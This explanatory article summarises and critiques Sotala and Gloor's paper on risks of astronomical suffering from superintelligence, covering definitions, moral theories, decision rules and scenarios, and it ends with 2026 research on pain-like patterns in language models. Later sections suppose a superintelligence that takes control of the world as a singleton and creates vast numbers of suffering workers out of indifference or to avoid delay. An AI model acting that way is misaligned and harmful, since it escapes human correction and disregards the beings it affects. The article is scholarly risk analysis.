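# Sotala and Gloor's "Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering"

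## The paper and what it means by a suffering risk

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* is a paper by Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor about the possibility that the future will contain suffering on an unprecedented scale. It appeared in December 2017 in *Informatica*, a computing journal. Sotala and Gloor argue that such futures are about as severe and as probable as human extinction, and that a very powerful AI could either cause or prevent them.

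Sotala and Gloor both worked at the time for the Foundational Research Institute in Berlin, the research arm of the Effective Altruism Foundation. Effective altruism is a movement for doing the most good with limited resources. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), Sotala traced the institute's work to the moral intuition that reducing suffering, especially extreme suffering, has a special priority. The institute is now called the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). According to its *About us* page, it became an independent British charity at the end of 2021 and still holds that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering. Many philosophers reject strong forms of this view, so Sotala and Gloor try to argue from premises that people who don't hold it would share.

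Sotala and Gloor take much of their vocabulary from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A *superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. An *existential risk* is a risk of wiping out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or of permanently and severely reducing its potential. Besides extinction, this includes a global tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could be a world government or a superintelligence without rivals, and Sotala and Gloor consider the second more plausible in the near future. *Alignment* means making an AI's goals and behaviour match the values that people want it to serve. If a superintelligence became a singleton, nobody could correct it afterwards, so the outcome would depend heavily on whether its makers had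 aligned it.

Sotala and Gloor add the *suffering risk*, or s-risk, to this vocabulary. This is a risk whose adverse outcome would bring about "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", far beyond everything that creatures on Earth have suffered so far. The comparison with all of history is plausible because future populations could be so large. They cite estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity could one day settle tens of millions of galaxies. If one in a billion of the minds around one star lived in agony, 10^16 minds would be suffering, more than a million times the number of humans alive today.

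For Sotala and Gloor, a risk merits work if its outcome is severe enough, it is reasonably probable, and people can reduce either its probability or its severity. Lucas Perry, who interviewed Sotala for the Future of Life Institute, gave three examples, each failing one condition. Losing a hair next week is nearly certain but trivial. If a stranger threatens to simulate 10^40 suffering minds unless you hand over a million dollars, the threatened outcome is terrible but almost surely won't happen. The death of the universe may be both terrible and certain, but it fails the third condition if nobody can do anything about it.

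Passing all three tests shows only that a risk deserves some work. Sotala and Gloor want to support the stronger conclusion that work on s-risks is comparable in importance to work on extinction, which requires comparing the sizes of the risks. They give arguments about severity and plausibility but no numerical probabilities, and Sotala told Perry that it was impossible to give any.

### From Tomasik's essay to the 2019 revision

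The idea is older than the paper. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), an essay he kept expanding until 2013, Brian Tomasik gave a probability of about 70% that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevents. He was counting only suffering, not happiness. One of his reasons was that life on a planet captures a tiny share of its star's energy, while a spacefaring civilisation could capture far more and use it for computation. Unless the minds in that computation hardly ever suffered, total suffering would rise. Tomasik thought that people who share his concern would probably lose if they fought colonisation, and would do better to let others expand into space in exchange for safeguards against suffering.

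David Althaus and Lukas Gloor turned the worry into a category of risk in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), now a Center on Long-Term Risk essay. They credit Tomasik with essentially coining the term. They objected that Bostrom's definition of existential risk lumps events that lead to vast suffering together with events that only end humanity or its prospects. They first wrote of "astronomical quantities of suffering", and Sittler's *The expected value of the long-term future* still reported that wording in January 2018. Their August 2019 revision instead defines s-risks as risks of suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means relative to expected future suffering, and more exactly to the part of it that people's actions can affect.

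The change excludes events that would involve far more suffering than Earth has seen so far, but little compared with what the future may hold. Let all the suffering on Earth so far be 1 unit, and suppose that people today can expect, and could influence, a million units in the future. A catastrophe of 100 units is an s-risk by Sotala and Gloor's definition, but not by the revised one, because it is only 0.01% of the expected total. The restriction to suffering that people can affect also matters, because if the universe contains endless suffering that no one can affect, counting it would make every preventable catastrophe look negligible.

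The drawback is that whether an event counts as an s-risk now depends on a forecast, so two people who agree about what the event would do can still disagree about the label because they expect different futures. Both definitions remain in use. The Center on Long-Term Risk kept the "cosmically significant" wording in its later introduction to the subject, while LessWrong's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, a reference page on a discussion forum, uses the comparison with Earth's past.

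### Worse than terminal

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by scope and severity. A risk can be personal, local or global. It can be endurable, so that its victims recover or find ways to cope, or terminal, so that it kills them or cripples their prospects for good. Existential risks fill the cell for global and terminal. Sotala and Gloor drop the local row and add a column:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal | Hellish |
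|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Extinction | Global hellscape |
| Personal | Theft of a car | Death | Long torture, then death |

Bostrom added the word "hellish" to a later version of his chart in 2013 but placed no outcome under it. His terminal category was already broad, though, and included life imprisonment and permanent enslavement, which many people would consider closer to torture than to a painless death.

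The new column makes sense only if some fates are worse than death. Sotala and Gloor cite a 2016 survey of hospital patients with severe illnesses, most of whom rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and confinement to bed as worse than dying. They concede that these ratings are predictions rather than reports of experience, but some people who do live with grave conditions choose euthanasia where the law allows it. The point is hard to deny for a single person, but less clear for a civilisation. A society in which some people suffer terribly also contains others who would much rather go on living, and one needs some way to weigh the two groups against each other.

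### Three classes of outcome

Sotala and Gloor start from a deliberately crude sum that counts a predominantly happy life as +1, a life that never exists as 0 and a predominantly unhappy life as −1. In a *net suffering outcome*, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time. In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones among everyone who will ever live. In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, a fraction of the population at some point suffers so much that the total exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history, whether or not unhappy lives outnumber happy ones.

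A world with 6 billion unhappy people and 4 billion happy ones has a sum of −2 billion, which makes it a net suffering outcome. If 50 billion more people then live, all of them happy, and nobody lives after them, the final count is 54 billion happy to 6 billion unhappy, so the outcome is not pan-generational. If those 50 billion instead divide in the original proportion, 30 billion unhappy to 20 billion happy, the final count is 36 billion unhappy to 24 billion happy, and the outcome is pan-generational. Sotala's example of an astronomical suffering outcome in the interview was one galaxy of people in terrible pain beside 500 galaxies of happy people. The balance is overwhelmingly positive, but the one galaxy still contains more misery than there has ever been on Earth.

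Only the astronomical class sets a minimum scale for the suffering. A world of ten people, six of them unhappy, is by definition a net suffering outcome because the unhappy are in the majority, yet nobody would call it an s-risk. If those ten are the only people who ever live, it is also pan-generational. A net outcome becomes an s-risk only when the suffering is also vast. The astronomical class, in turn, can miss suffering that never peaks but continues for billions of years, since the total could exceed all the suffering in Earth's past without doing so at any one time. Sotala and Gloor mention a pan-generational astronomical class in a footnote and set it aside for simplicity.

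Counting lives also leaves out how good or bad they are. Suppose that in one world six people live in mild, lasting gloom, worth −1 each, and four live in great joy, worth +10 each. Total well-being is +34, even though most people are unhappy. In a second world, four people endure lifelong torture, at −100 each, and six are contented, at +1 each. Most people there are happy, but the total is −394. Anyone who adds up well-being will prefer the first world, although it is the one that counts as a net suffering outcome.

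Whether these outcomes are also existential risks depends on what one takes humanity's potential to be. Sotala thought that net suffering outcomes fairly plainly qualify, since a civilisation of mostly miserable people has hardly fulfilled its potential, and that an astronomical outcome touching a small fraction of people might not. Althaus and Gloor's own example for the Center on Long-Term Risk is an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already has 10^35 happy ones. They class it as an s-risk and not an existential risk. Sittler offers a formula that helps to keep the ideas apart:

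V = Σ P(t) × N(t) × Q(t)

V is the expected value of the future, summed over all periods t. P(t) is the probability that civilisation survives to that period, N(t) is the expected number of beings who matter morally, and Q(t) is the average value of their lives. Extinction sets every later P to zero. If most lives are bad enough, Q becomes negative, and each further century and each newly settled planet lowers V. Q may barely change if the beings in only one of 501 galaxies are in agony.

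### How different moral views rank them

Classical utilitarians add up happiness, subtract suffering and give the two equal weight. According to Sotala and Gloor, they would want to avoid astronomical and net suffering outcomes but might accept them for the sake of even more happiness, and they would reject a pan-generational outcome under all circumstances. That last claim holds for the crude sum of plus and minus ones but not for classical utilitarianism itself. If the six gloomy and four joyful people were everyone who ever lived, a classical utilitarian would still prefer their world to an empty one.

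People who add up other goods, such as satisfied preferences or human flourishing, reach much the same conclusion, except that severe suffering tends to ruin those goods as well. Rights theorists can object to such a future if people or animals have a right not to suffer needlessly, or if the victims cannot escape and so lose their autonomy. Sotala and Gloor do not say how a rights theorist would rank such a future against extinction, and it is hard to see how they could, since rights cannot be straightforwardly added up.

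People whose intuitions give suffering special weight see extinction as less bad compared with astronomical suffering. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Some people think we should make existing people happy rather than create new happy people, so relieving a million people in pain comes before creating ten million happy ones. Others believe that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. On another view, with roots in Buddhism and Epicureanism, happiness is the absence of suffering and pleasure is valuable only as relief. Someone who strongly holds one of these views has little reason to accept one galaxy full of agony in exchange for 500 full of happiness.

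Althaus and Gloor express the disagreement in terms of a person's "normative exchange rate", the amount of happiness that, by that person's values, makes up for a given amount of suffering. Preventing extinction is good by those values only if the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering exceeds the rate. At a ratio of 10 to 1, a classical utilitarian with a rate of 1 would favor preventing extinction, but someone with a rate of 100 would not. Some effective altruists had told Althaus and Gloor that they expected a ratio of a million to one, at which both would favor it. Althaus and Gloor thought that estimate was far too high.

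### The intuitions on the other side

Sotala and Gloor state in a footnote that they do not survey the intuitions against giving priority to suffering. Some of these are strong. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), Ord argues against views on which happiness counts for nothing, or for less than suffering. If happiness counts for nothing, we should not care whether a painless utopia loses nearly all its joy. If any suffering outweighs any amount of happiness, we should ruin that utopia to spare one inhabitant the prick of a thorn.

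Neither example counts against the belief that only torture is beyond compensation, but Ord has a longer argument against it. It starts with a series of pains from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If no pain in the series is infinitely worse than the next, agony is only finitely many times as bad as one person's pinprick, and so is the agony of a million people. Some amount of happiness, perhaps one good year of life, outweighs a pinprick. So if happiness can keep growing by small steps, some enormous amount of it outweighs a million agonies. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to accept a sharp break somewhere, for instance between two almost identical pains of which one is infinitely worse. Ord grants that a person might accept this if pressed.

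What Ord calls his main argument also applies to milder views. Suppose everyone would gladly take 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness. If happiness has a tenth of the moral weight of suffering, those 10 units count for only 1, and one must forbid an exchange that leaves everyone better off. Knutsson (2016) replied that Ord makes strong claims without caveats or references to publications that dispute them. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* adds that he misdescribes negative utilitarianism and the views of Karl Popper, from whom the idea derives. The dispute mostly doesn't affect prioritarians, since they approve of any exchange that raises a person's overall well-being. It doesn't threaten the modest claim that vast suffering is worth preventing either, because classical utilitarians also accept that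 claim.

The slogan about making people happy has a different problem. In *Population axiology* (2017), a survey of theories about the value of different populations, Greaves finds it remarkably hard to build an acceptable theory on the idea that adding people is neutral. If adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as before, then adding someone with a well-being of 5 and adding the same person with a well-being of 100 result in equally good worlds, when the second is plainly better. A theory that counts only people who exist now implies that a future in which an entirely new population lives in bliss is no better than one in which an entirely new population lives in hell.

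Most victims of s-risks do not exist yet, so a theory that leaves out future people leaves out their torment as well as their happiness. Sotala and Gloor need an asymmetry on which we have no reason to create happy lives but a strong reason not to create miserable ones. They quote Greaves's verdict and name two philosophers, David Benatar and Christoph Fehige, whose views avoid the problem. On those views, however, a new life is neutral at best, and only if it contains no suffering or frustrated preferences. Simply adding up welfare has its own problem, the "Repugnant Conclusion" that for any population of excellent lives, a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better. Greaves reports several proofs that no theory of population can satisfy every condition that initially looks compelling.

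### Maxipok and maximin

Sotala and Gloor also revisit two decision rules that Bostrom had discussed. Following *maxipok* means maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Following *maximin* means choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. Bostrom recommended maxipok as a rule of thumb but rejected maximin, because he thought it would require us to act as if extinction were impending, and that we should then all start "partying as if there were no tomorrow". Sotala and Gloor answer that hellish futures would be worse than extinction, so someone who follows maximin would try to avoid them and might not behave very differently from someone who follows maxipok.

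Sotala and Gloor are right that Bostrom's objection works only if extinction is the worst possible outcome. But maximin and maxipok are less similar than supposed, since they can require opposite choices. Suppose one action leads to a good future with probability 99% and to hell with probability 1%, while another makes extinction certain. Maximin requires choosing extinction, because the worst result of the gamble is hell. Maxipok requires choosing the gamble, because it gives a 99% chance of an OK outcome and extinction gives none. Reducing the chance of hell to one in a billion wouldn't change the choice under maximin, which doesn't take probabilities into account. If a good future is worth G, hell −H and extinction zero, someone who maximises expected value takes the gamble whenever 0.99G is greater than 0.01H, that is, when hell is less than 99 times as bad as the good future is good.

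Any civilisation that survives has some chance, however small, of ending in hell, so a strict follower of maximin would seem to have to favour certain extinction in general. This resembles the philosopher R. N. Smart's objection to negative utilitarianism, which Ord repeats, that someone fully committed to minimising suffering would support destroying the world.

Maxipok does not distinguish between failures that differ greatly in how bad they are. Suppose two projects each have a 90% chance of success, but failure means extinction in one case and hell in the other. The probability of an OK outcome is the same, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either. If Althaus and Gloor are right that a relatively small pocket of misery in a happy universe is not an existential catastrophe, such a future even counts as OK. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Against Maxipok*, make the related objection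 that the rule relies on the assumption that possible futures fall into two sharply separate clusters, good and bad. Sotala and Gloor keep the rule but ask readers to remember that "existential catastrophe" covers futures of negative value as well as futures of no value.

Their practical advice applies whichever of the rules one accepts. Sotala described the kind of dilemma they have in mind, in which some other danger is about to kill everyone and an unreliable AI might either avert it or cause enormous suffering. People with different values will disagree about whether to switch it on. Sotala and Gloor suggest that these people look for measures they can pursue together, ones that lower one risk without raising the other or that lower both, rather than fight over such cases. It is not always obvious which measures qualify. Althaus and Gloor mention disaster shelters, which may make humanity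 more likely to survive a catastrophe but could lead to a worse future if the survivors rebuild with worse values and fiercer arms races.

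## Suffering that a superintelligence could prevent

These outcomes deserve little work if they almost certainly won't happen, however bad they are. Sotala and Gloor therefore consider how likely they are, starting with futures in which nobody is in overall control. In such futures, competition may push people into creating suffering that none of them wants, or cruel people may create it deliberately because nobody can stop them.

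A singleton could stop both. Competition is dangerous because anyone who refuses to join in loses to those who do, but if a single agency sets the rules for everyone, nobody loses by holding back. The same agency could enforce a ban on torture everywhere, since no rival could shelter the torturers. This is why Sotala and Gloor think that a superintelligence could prevent almost any outcome once it had become a singleton. They mention that a singleton could also arise through a world government or through everyone gradually coming to share the same values and goals. However, Sotala said in the Future of Life Institute interview that he could not foresee very many paths other than superintelligence.

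All of this assumes that the singleton has good values. Sotala and Gloor write only that a superintelligence "might choose" to prevent suffering, depending on what it values. Obedience to its makers would not be enough, because they may not care about animals or digital minds. The "cure" in the paper's title therefore requires a superintelligence that gains control of the world and cares about everyone who can suffer.

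Weaker remedies might also help against competition. States could agree to ban a harmful practice, and where defence is much easier than attack, a society could keep its own standards without fearing its neighbours. But neither remedy would protect the victims of a society that approves of cruelty.

### Competition that favours misery

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the starkest version of the competition scenario. He imagines an economy in which most minds are brain emulations, computer simulations of particular human brains that think and work as the originals did. People could copy these workers like any other software. Bostrom points out that we cannot know that happy minds are the most productive under all conditions. If anxious or unhappy ones worked harder, employers would have a reason to run those instead. He compares their lives to running up a steep treadmill,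 aching and out of breath, when the next break is 49 years away and is also the moment of death.

Even a small advantage could be decisive. Suppose an economy starts with equal numbers of anxious and contented emulations, and owners spend their earnings on more copies. If the anxious population grows 1% more than the contented one in each round of copying, it will be about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 rounds. This would happen even if no owner wanted anyone to be unhappy, and an owner who paid for contented workers out of kindness would end up with a tiny share of the economy.

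The economist Robin Hanson is more optimistic in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes emulations that also work most of the time but are generally happy. Sotala and Gloor object that this depends on a coincidence between what the economy rewards and what is good for the workers. That is a fair objection, but Bostrom's scenario also depends on a coincidence, between productivity and misery. Which scenario is right depends on facts about minds that nobody has built yet.

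Sotala and Gloor's broader point comes from a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. He collected cases, such as arms races and overused common land, in which people must either sacrifice something they value or lose to competitors who do. Nearly everyone would be better off if every country halved its military and spent the savings on infrastructure, but this doesn't happen because no country has an incentive to go first. Similarly, a world where everybody wants less suffering could still produce a great deal of it. Sotala added in the interview that evolution has filled nature with suffering without any agent directing it.

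This shows that competition can override people's wishes, but not that the result will be painful rather than merely pointless. To address this, Sotala and Gloor add two ideas. One is the Anna Karenina principle, named after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Researchers have applied it to the domestication of animals and to the stability of the microbes that live in them, where many things have to go right and a single failure can ruin the result. If a good life requires five independent conditions and a random change has an 80% chance of leaving each one intact, all five survive only about a third of the time.

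The other idea is that bad events affect people more than good ones. Sotala and Gloor cite a 2001 review by the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues, who found this pattern across many areas of research. On average, people never fully recover their former well-being after disability, widowhood or divorce, whereas the gain from a marriage or a new job fades almost completely. Sotala and Gloor conclude that if competition changes the world more or less at random, most changes will be for the worse and the damage will last. They add that this suggests, but does not guarantee, a future of massive suffering.

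Neither idea is quite enough. A change that destroys a condition for happiness may leave a world in which nobody feels anything, so happiness is lost but no suffering is created. Competitive pressures are not random, since they favour whatever is productive. And Baumeister's evidence concerns human brains. In a note to *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (2018), Gloor considers an evolutionary explanation for why our worst experiences seem stronger than our best. An animal that could make itself blissful at will would stop looking for food and mates, while few animals would torture themselves if they could. Natural selection would therefore have acted more strongly against easy access to bliss than against easy access to agony. If that is right, engineers might build minds that lack the imbalance. Gloor also describes the opposing view, that in any mind suffering would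 have an urgency that happiness lacks.

Sotala and Gloor also raise an objection to their own argument. A 2001 study by Robert Biswas-Diener and Ed Diener found that people living in slums were less satisfied with their lives than richer people, but more satisfied than one might expect. One mother who had lost two daughters still took joy in her marriage, her daily prayers and her surviving son, who was about to start work at a bakery. If people can find this much to enjoy in such conditions, a harsh future might contain less misery than its description suggests.

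Sotala and Gloor reply that the study mainly measured life satisfaction, a judgement about one's life as a whole that can differ from how one feels day to day. Later research by Diener and colleagues linked satisfaction to material prosperity, but linked feelings to autonomy, respect and having people to count on in an emergency. So a poor family with close neighbours may feel better than its satisfaction scores suggest, while an emulation with plenty of computing power but no control over its time may feel worse. Sotala and Gloor leave a proper review of this research to others.

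### Technology that enables cruelty

In the second scenario, some people want the suffering. Sotala and Gloor think active sadism is fairly rare today, but point out that Romans watched gladiators who were forced to fight and that medieval crowds enjoyed cruelty to animals. Many people still want criminals to suffer severely. Some individuals want to hurt others for its own sake, and organisations have sometimes supported them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo punished even "impure thoughts" with rituals that amounted to torture, and kidnapped, drugged or killed members who tried to leave.

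Death currently limits what a torturer can do to a victim, but advanced technology could remove that limit. A society might keep criminals alive to punish them forever, or repair slaves' every injury so that their owners could injure them again. Sotala and Gloor mention an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a killer spends thousands of years in solitary confinement while the same Christmas song plays over and over.

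Games could involve far more victims. Someone playing a computer game today may kill thousands of computer-controlled characters before finishing it. If the characters in a future game could suffer, each player could hurt thousands of beings that existed only to be hurt. If 100 million players each killed 5,000 of them, there would be 500 billion victims, about sixty times the number of people now alive.

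That would be monstrous, but it would fall well short of an s-risk by Sotala and Gloor's definition. Farms and slaughterhouses kill a similar number of animals in six or seven years, and they account for only a small part of all the suffering in Earth's history. To qualify, the games would have to continue for a very long time or spread to many planets, and their characters would have to be sentient. Game designers need characters that behave convincingly, and if unfeeling ones could do that at lower cost, most designers would have no reason to create sentient ones. A sadist, however, may insist on a victim who really suffers. The scale of this scenario therefore depends on whether convincing behaviour requires sentience and, if it doesn't, on how many people want real victims and can make them.

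### Good intentions and their limits

Bostrom gave a reason to dismiss such worries in 2003, when he argued that a civilisation able to settle space on a massive scale would probably also be able to give its members lives worth living, so one could assume that it would. Sotala and Gloor strengthen the case by adding that people want the future to go well for selfish as well as altruistic reasons, whereas "no one intrinsically wants things to go badly". This seems to conflict with their own discussion of sadists, though a person can enjoy hurting particular victims without wanting the whole future to be terrible. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make the optimistic case at greater length in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They expect that our descendants will broadly share the values that people today would hold on reflection, and will have the technology to act on them.

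Sotala and Gloor answer that being able to do something is different from doing it. By 2005 Bostrom himself was warning that technology and evolutionary pressure might gradually eliminate everything worth caring about. Sotala and Gloor cite World Food Programme figures according to which 795 million people go hungry while a third of all food is wasted. Better ships made it possible to carry close to 12 million Africans into slavery. Sotala and Gloor also cite the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who argue that people care too little about the distant future and about large numbers of victims, and the psychologist Joshua Greene, who argues that morality evolved to help "us" cooperate against "them".

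Factory farming is their best example, since it is modern and still growing. In 2012 people slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food. By the early 2020s people were slaughtering more than 80 billion land animals a year, mostly chickens, according to Food and Agriculture Organization statistics. In the interview, Sotala said history shows no consistent trend towards less suffering worldwide. He thought it plausible, though controversial, that farming has already made humanity's overall balance of happiness and suffering negative.

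In 2017, Ben West drew a different lesson from the same farms. He argued that people who buy cheap meat are "not evil, just lazy". They want the meat rather than the suffering, so if growing meat from cells becomes cheaper than raising animals, the farms will disappear without any major change in people's morals. Machines had similarly reduced the demand for forced labour. West acknowledged that massive suffering was still possible, and that a desire for efficiency could also lead to games full of sentient characters. His argument works only where the painless method is cheaper, and Bostrom and Hanson disagree about whether that is true of brain emulations.

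In 2012, Carl Shulman imagined civilisations that devote some of their resources to computers built to produce as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible per unit of energy. If a unit of energy can produce as much pleasure as suffering, even a slight preference for pleasure could make the total positive, regardless of what ordinary minds feel. Suppose a civilisation has 1,000 units of energy. It uses 989 to run ordinary minds, at a value of −1 per unit, 10 for optimised pleasure, at +1,000 per unit, and 1 for optimised suffering, at −1,000. The sum is 10,000 − 1,000 − 989 = 8,011, although every ordinary mind is unhappy.

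Sotala and Gloor accept that this makes net suffering outcomes less likely, but they note that a singleton without compassion could prevent anyone from creating optimised happiness. The power that could end competition could therefore also remove this safeguard. Astronomical suffering also remains possible, because the single unit spent on agony could be vast in absolute terms, and someone might produce it to extort concessions from those who care. The positive total in the example also assumes that pleasure and suffering count equally. Counting suffering six times as heavily would make it negative.

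### Adding up unlikely routes

In their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor argue that only one of these scenarios has to happen, though each may seem far-fetched on its own. They cite research showing that people tend to underestimate the probability that at least one of several events will occur, and sometimes rate it below the probability of one of those events alone.

Althaus and Gloor don't assign probabilities to the individual routes. If ten routes are independent and each has a probability of 1%, the chance that at least one comes about is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. If they are fully correlated, so that they all happen or none does, the chance is only 1%. The real figure is presumably in between, because many routes share requirements. For instance, digital minds may have to be capable of suffering, and civilisation may have to spread beyond Earth. Listing more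 routes adds little if they all depend on the same doubtful condition. If ten routes all need a condition that has a 2% chance of being met, and each then has an independent 50% chance, each route still has a probability of 1%, but the chance that at least one comes about is just under 2%.

Althaus and Gloor concede in a footnote that an indifferent process might also create happy minds by accident, and that the different ways this could happen add up too. They give two reasons why the suffering may still matter more. First, anyone who gives some priority to suffering will weigh the accidental misery more heavily than the accidental joy. Second, fewer arrangements of matter would produce something people value highly than would produce serious suffering. They suggest that many people would see little value in an isolated mind that formed by chance, felt a few seconds of bliss and vanished.

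The first reason is a moral judgement and doesn't make suffering more probable. The second depends on what one values. Someone who thinks a good life needs friendship, knowledge and a history will think accidental success is rare, but for a classical utilitarian the few seconds of bliss count in full. Althaus and Gloor themselves expect the future to contain more happiness than suffering, and plausibly much more, if one weighs extreme happiness and extreme suffering equally. They think most of that expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures with enormous amounts of it, so a typical future could be much worse than the average.

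### "Comparable" to extinction

In their abstract, Sotala and Gloor call s-risks comparable to extinction in both probability and severity. Their arguments show that vast suffering could come about in several ways, but they don't establish that it is about as probable as extinction, because the paper estimates neither probability. When Perry suggested in June 2018 that s-risks were low in probability, Sotala replied that some people at the institute considered them perhaps even more probable than extinction, though this depended on many assumptions. He thought it impossible to put a number on this, so later in the interview he claimed only that an s-risk was plausible and had a reasonable probability. That claim may justify some work on s-risks, but it doesn't support calling their probability comparable to that of extinction.

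Gloor was more willing to give numbers in his 2018 post. He wrote it for people with "downside-focused" values, his term for values that in practice recommend making bad outcomes less likely rather than making excellent ones more likely. He estimated that a near-perfect future with space colonisation was about 40 times less likely than all the futures in which colonisation produces much less happiness combined. His own reasoning suggested a factor of about 100, but he lowered it because other people were more optimistic. He would become more hopeful if, for example, many countries banned factory farming within a few decades.

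The larger group includes many mediocre and fairly good futures, so this estimate does not mean that s-risks are 40 times as likely as utopia. Gloor thought very few futures would have space filled with beings of whom 90% suffer moderately, 10% suffer severely and hardly any are happy. He expected most futures with a great deal of suffering to contain happiness too, and sometimes far more happiness than suffering. He also warned against taking comfort from the absence of a third world war. If a few enormous catastrophes cause most of the harm in history, several quiet decades are weak evidence that the next one won't come.

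A reader later asked under the post whether anyone had assigned probabilities to the bad outcomes it described. Someone replied that nobody had done so in any principled way, but that very good futures seemed "a lot more likely" than very bad ones, because a future civilisation would try to bring about the good ones, while the very bad ones would require things to go wrong in very specific ways. The replier thought it reasonable to treat moderately good and moderately bad futures as about equally likely. This was evidently Gloor, since he said he would "nowadays" qualify the post's distinction between downside-focused and other values.

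His reply reverses the Anna Karenina principle for the extremes, since on this view hell, like happiness, requires many conditions to be met. Gloor did not think this settled what people should work on. Someone who cares above all about suffering would act on a small probability of hell, while someone who gives happiness equal weight would need a large one, so he expected that disagreements would rarely depend on the probabilities themselves.

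## Suffering that a superintelligence could cause

A superintelligence able to end cruelty everywhere could also fill the universe with suffering minds, and nobody could stop it. Sotala and Gloor do not assume that it would be malicious. In the three cases they describe, it creates these minds because it needs workers, because it wants minds to study or bargain with, or because it is trying to build a utopia and gets something wrong.

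### Suffering subroutines

A superintelligence with large ambitions might build robots to mine asteroids and software agents to design spacecraft. *Suffering subroutines* are subordinate agents or processes like these that can suffer while doing their work. They would need a way to learn what to avoid, and pain serves that purpose in animals. Sotala and Gloor suggest that since evolution produced pain, it may be the simplest solution, so a superintelligence might adopt it too. Humans evolved to feel empathy partly because they had to cooperate with each other, but a singleton wouldn't have to cooperate with anyone, so it might lack empathy for its subroutines.

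Such workers might feel no joy, depending on what function joy serves. Sotala and Gloor use the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's 1998 theory that negative emotions push people towards specific responses. Fear makes us want to escape, anger makes us want to attack and disgust makes us want to get rid of something. Positive emotions have vaguer effects. Joy makes people want to play, which gradually builds up their strength, skills and friendships. A superintelligence running a command economy would want its workers to respond to danger in fixed ways, but it might not want them to build up resources of their own. It could therefore give them something like fear without anything like joy. If such workers made up most of the population, the outcome could fall into any of the paper's three classes.

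The argument from evolution is weaker than it looks, because natural selection can only modify animals that already exist. The fact that pain is common therefore doesn't show that an engineer starting afresh would choose it. A learning system needs to rank outcomes, but it doesn't necessarily need to treat any of them as bad. Suppose a robot scores 0 for taking a safe route and −10 for a dangerous one. If its designer adds 20 to both scores, the robot will still learn to take the safe route. If negative scores felt bad and positive ones felt good, the robot would do the same work without suffering once its scores were raised. Nobody knows whether feelings would follow scores, and even if they did, an AI indifferent to suffering would have no reason to prefer the higher scores.

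Sotala and Gloor list three pathways to this outcome, including *anthropocentrism* and *indifference*. In anthropocentrism, the makers program the AI to care only about humans or sufficiently human-like minds, so it disregards the suffering of its workers. In indifference, alignment fails and the AI places no value on avoiding anyone's suffering.

In the *uncooperativeness* scenario, the AI cares about suffering but cares more about avoiding delay. Its goal is something like classical utilitarianism, and it makes no concessions to people with other values. Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in colonising space loses 10^14 potential lives. If developing painless workers took one day, the delay would lose 86,400 × 10^14, or about 8.6 × 10^18, lives. An AI that took the estimate literally, and considered a miserable life as bad as a happy life is good, would create up to that many miserable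 workers rather than wait a day.

### How simple a suffering mind can be

All of this depends on which systems can suffer. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Sotala described Tomasik's view that perhaps any kind of negative feedback amounts to some suffering. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whom Sotala and Gloor cite, has stricter requirements, including a specific kind of self-model. If Tomasik is right, even an aligned superintelligence could hardly avoid creating suffering subroutines, because it would need feedback. The question would then be how much the suffering of very simple systems matters. If Metzinger is right, an AI could run trillions of processes without any suffering, unless the work required that kind of self-model.

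Sotala leaned towards the view that a system can feel pain without suffering. His example was pain asymbolia, a condition that can follow brain injury, in which people recognise pain but don't mind it. He described pain as a signal that draws attention to something, and suffering as not wanting to be aware of it. An athlete may welcome the ache of hard exercise, and Sotala had noticed in his own meditation practice that the same pain could involve much less suffering. He admitted that he had no rigorous philosophical argument for this view. If he is right, a superintelligence could keep the useful signal without the suffering, but it would still need a reason to do so.

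### Evidence from current AI systems

In 2026, several groups tested large language models, the systems behind chatbots, for states that work like pleasure or pain. Researchers call such states *functional* if they have the same causes and effects as the feelings, whether or not the system feels anything. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for an internal pattern specific to pain in 25 models with publicly available weights. They used 200 sentences. Half described pain, including grief and humiliation, and half were controls describing other things, such as fear, anger or harmless bodily sensations. In every model, they found a pattern that separated the two groups. With naturally worded sentences, it ranked a random pain sentence above a random control sentence 93% to 100% of the time.

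In 420 short conversations, the pattern averaged 0.43 standard deviations above the mean when a user insulted the model, rejected its work or otherwise mistreated it, and 0.60 below the mean when the user was suffering. It was lowest when users had migraines or broken arms, lower even than in casual chat. Tagliabue and colleagues caution that they took the readings just before the model replied, so the pattern might represent the pain of whoever speaks next rather than the model's own.

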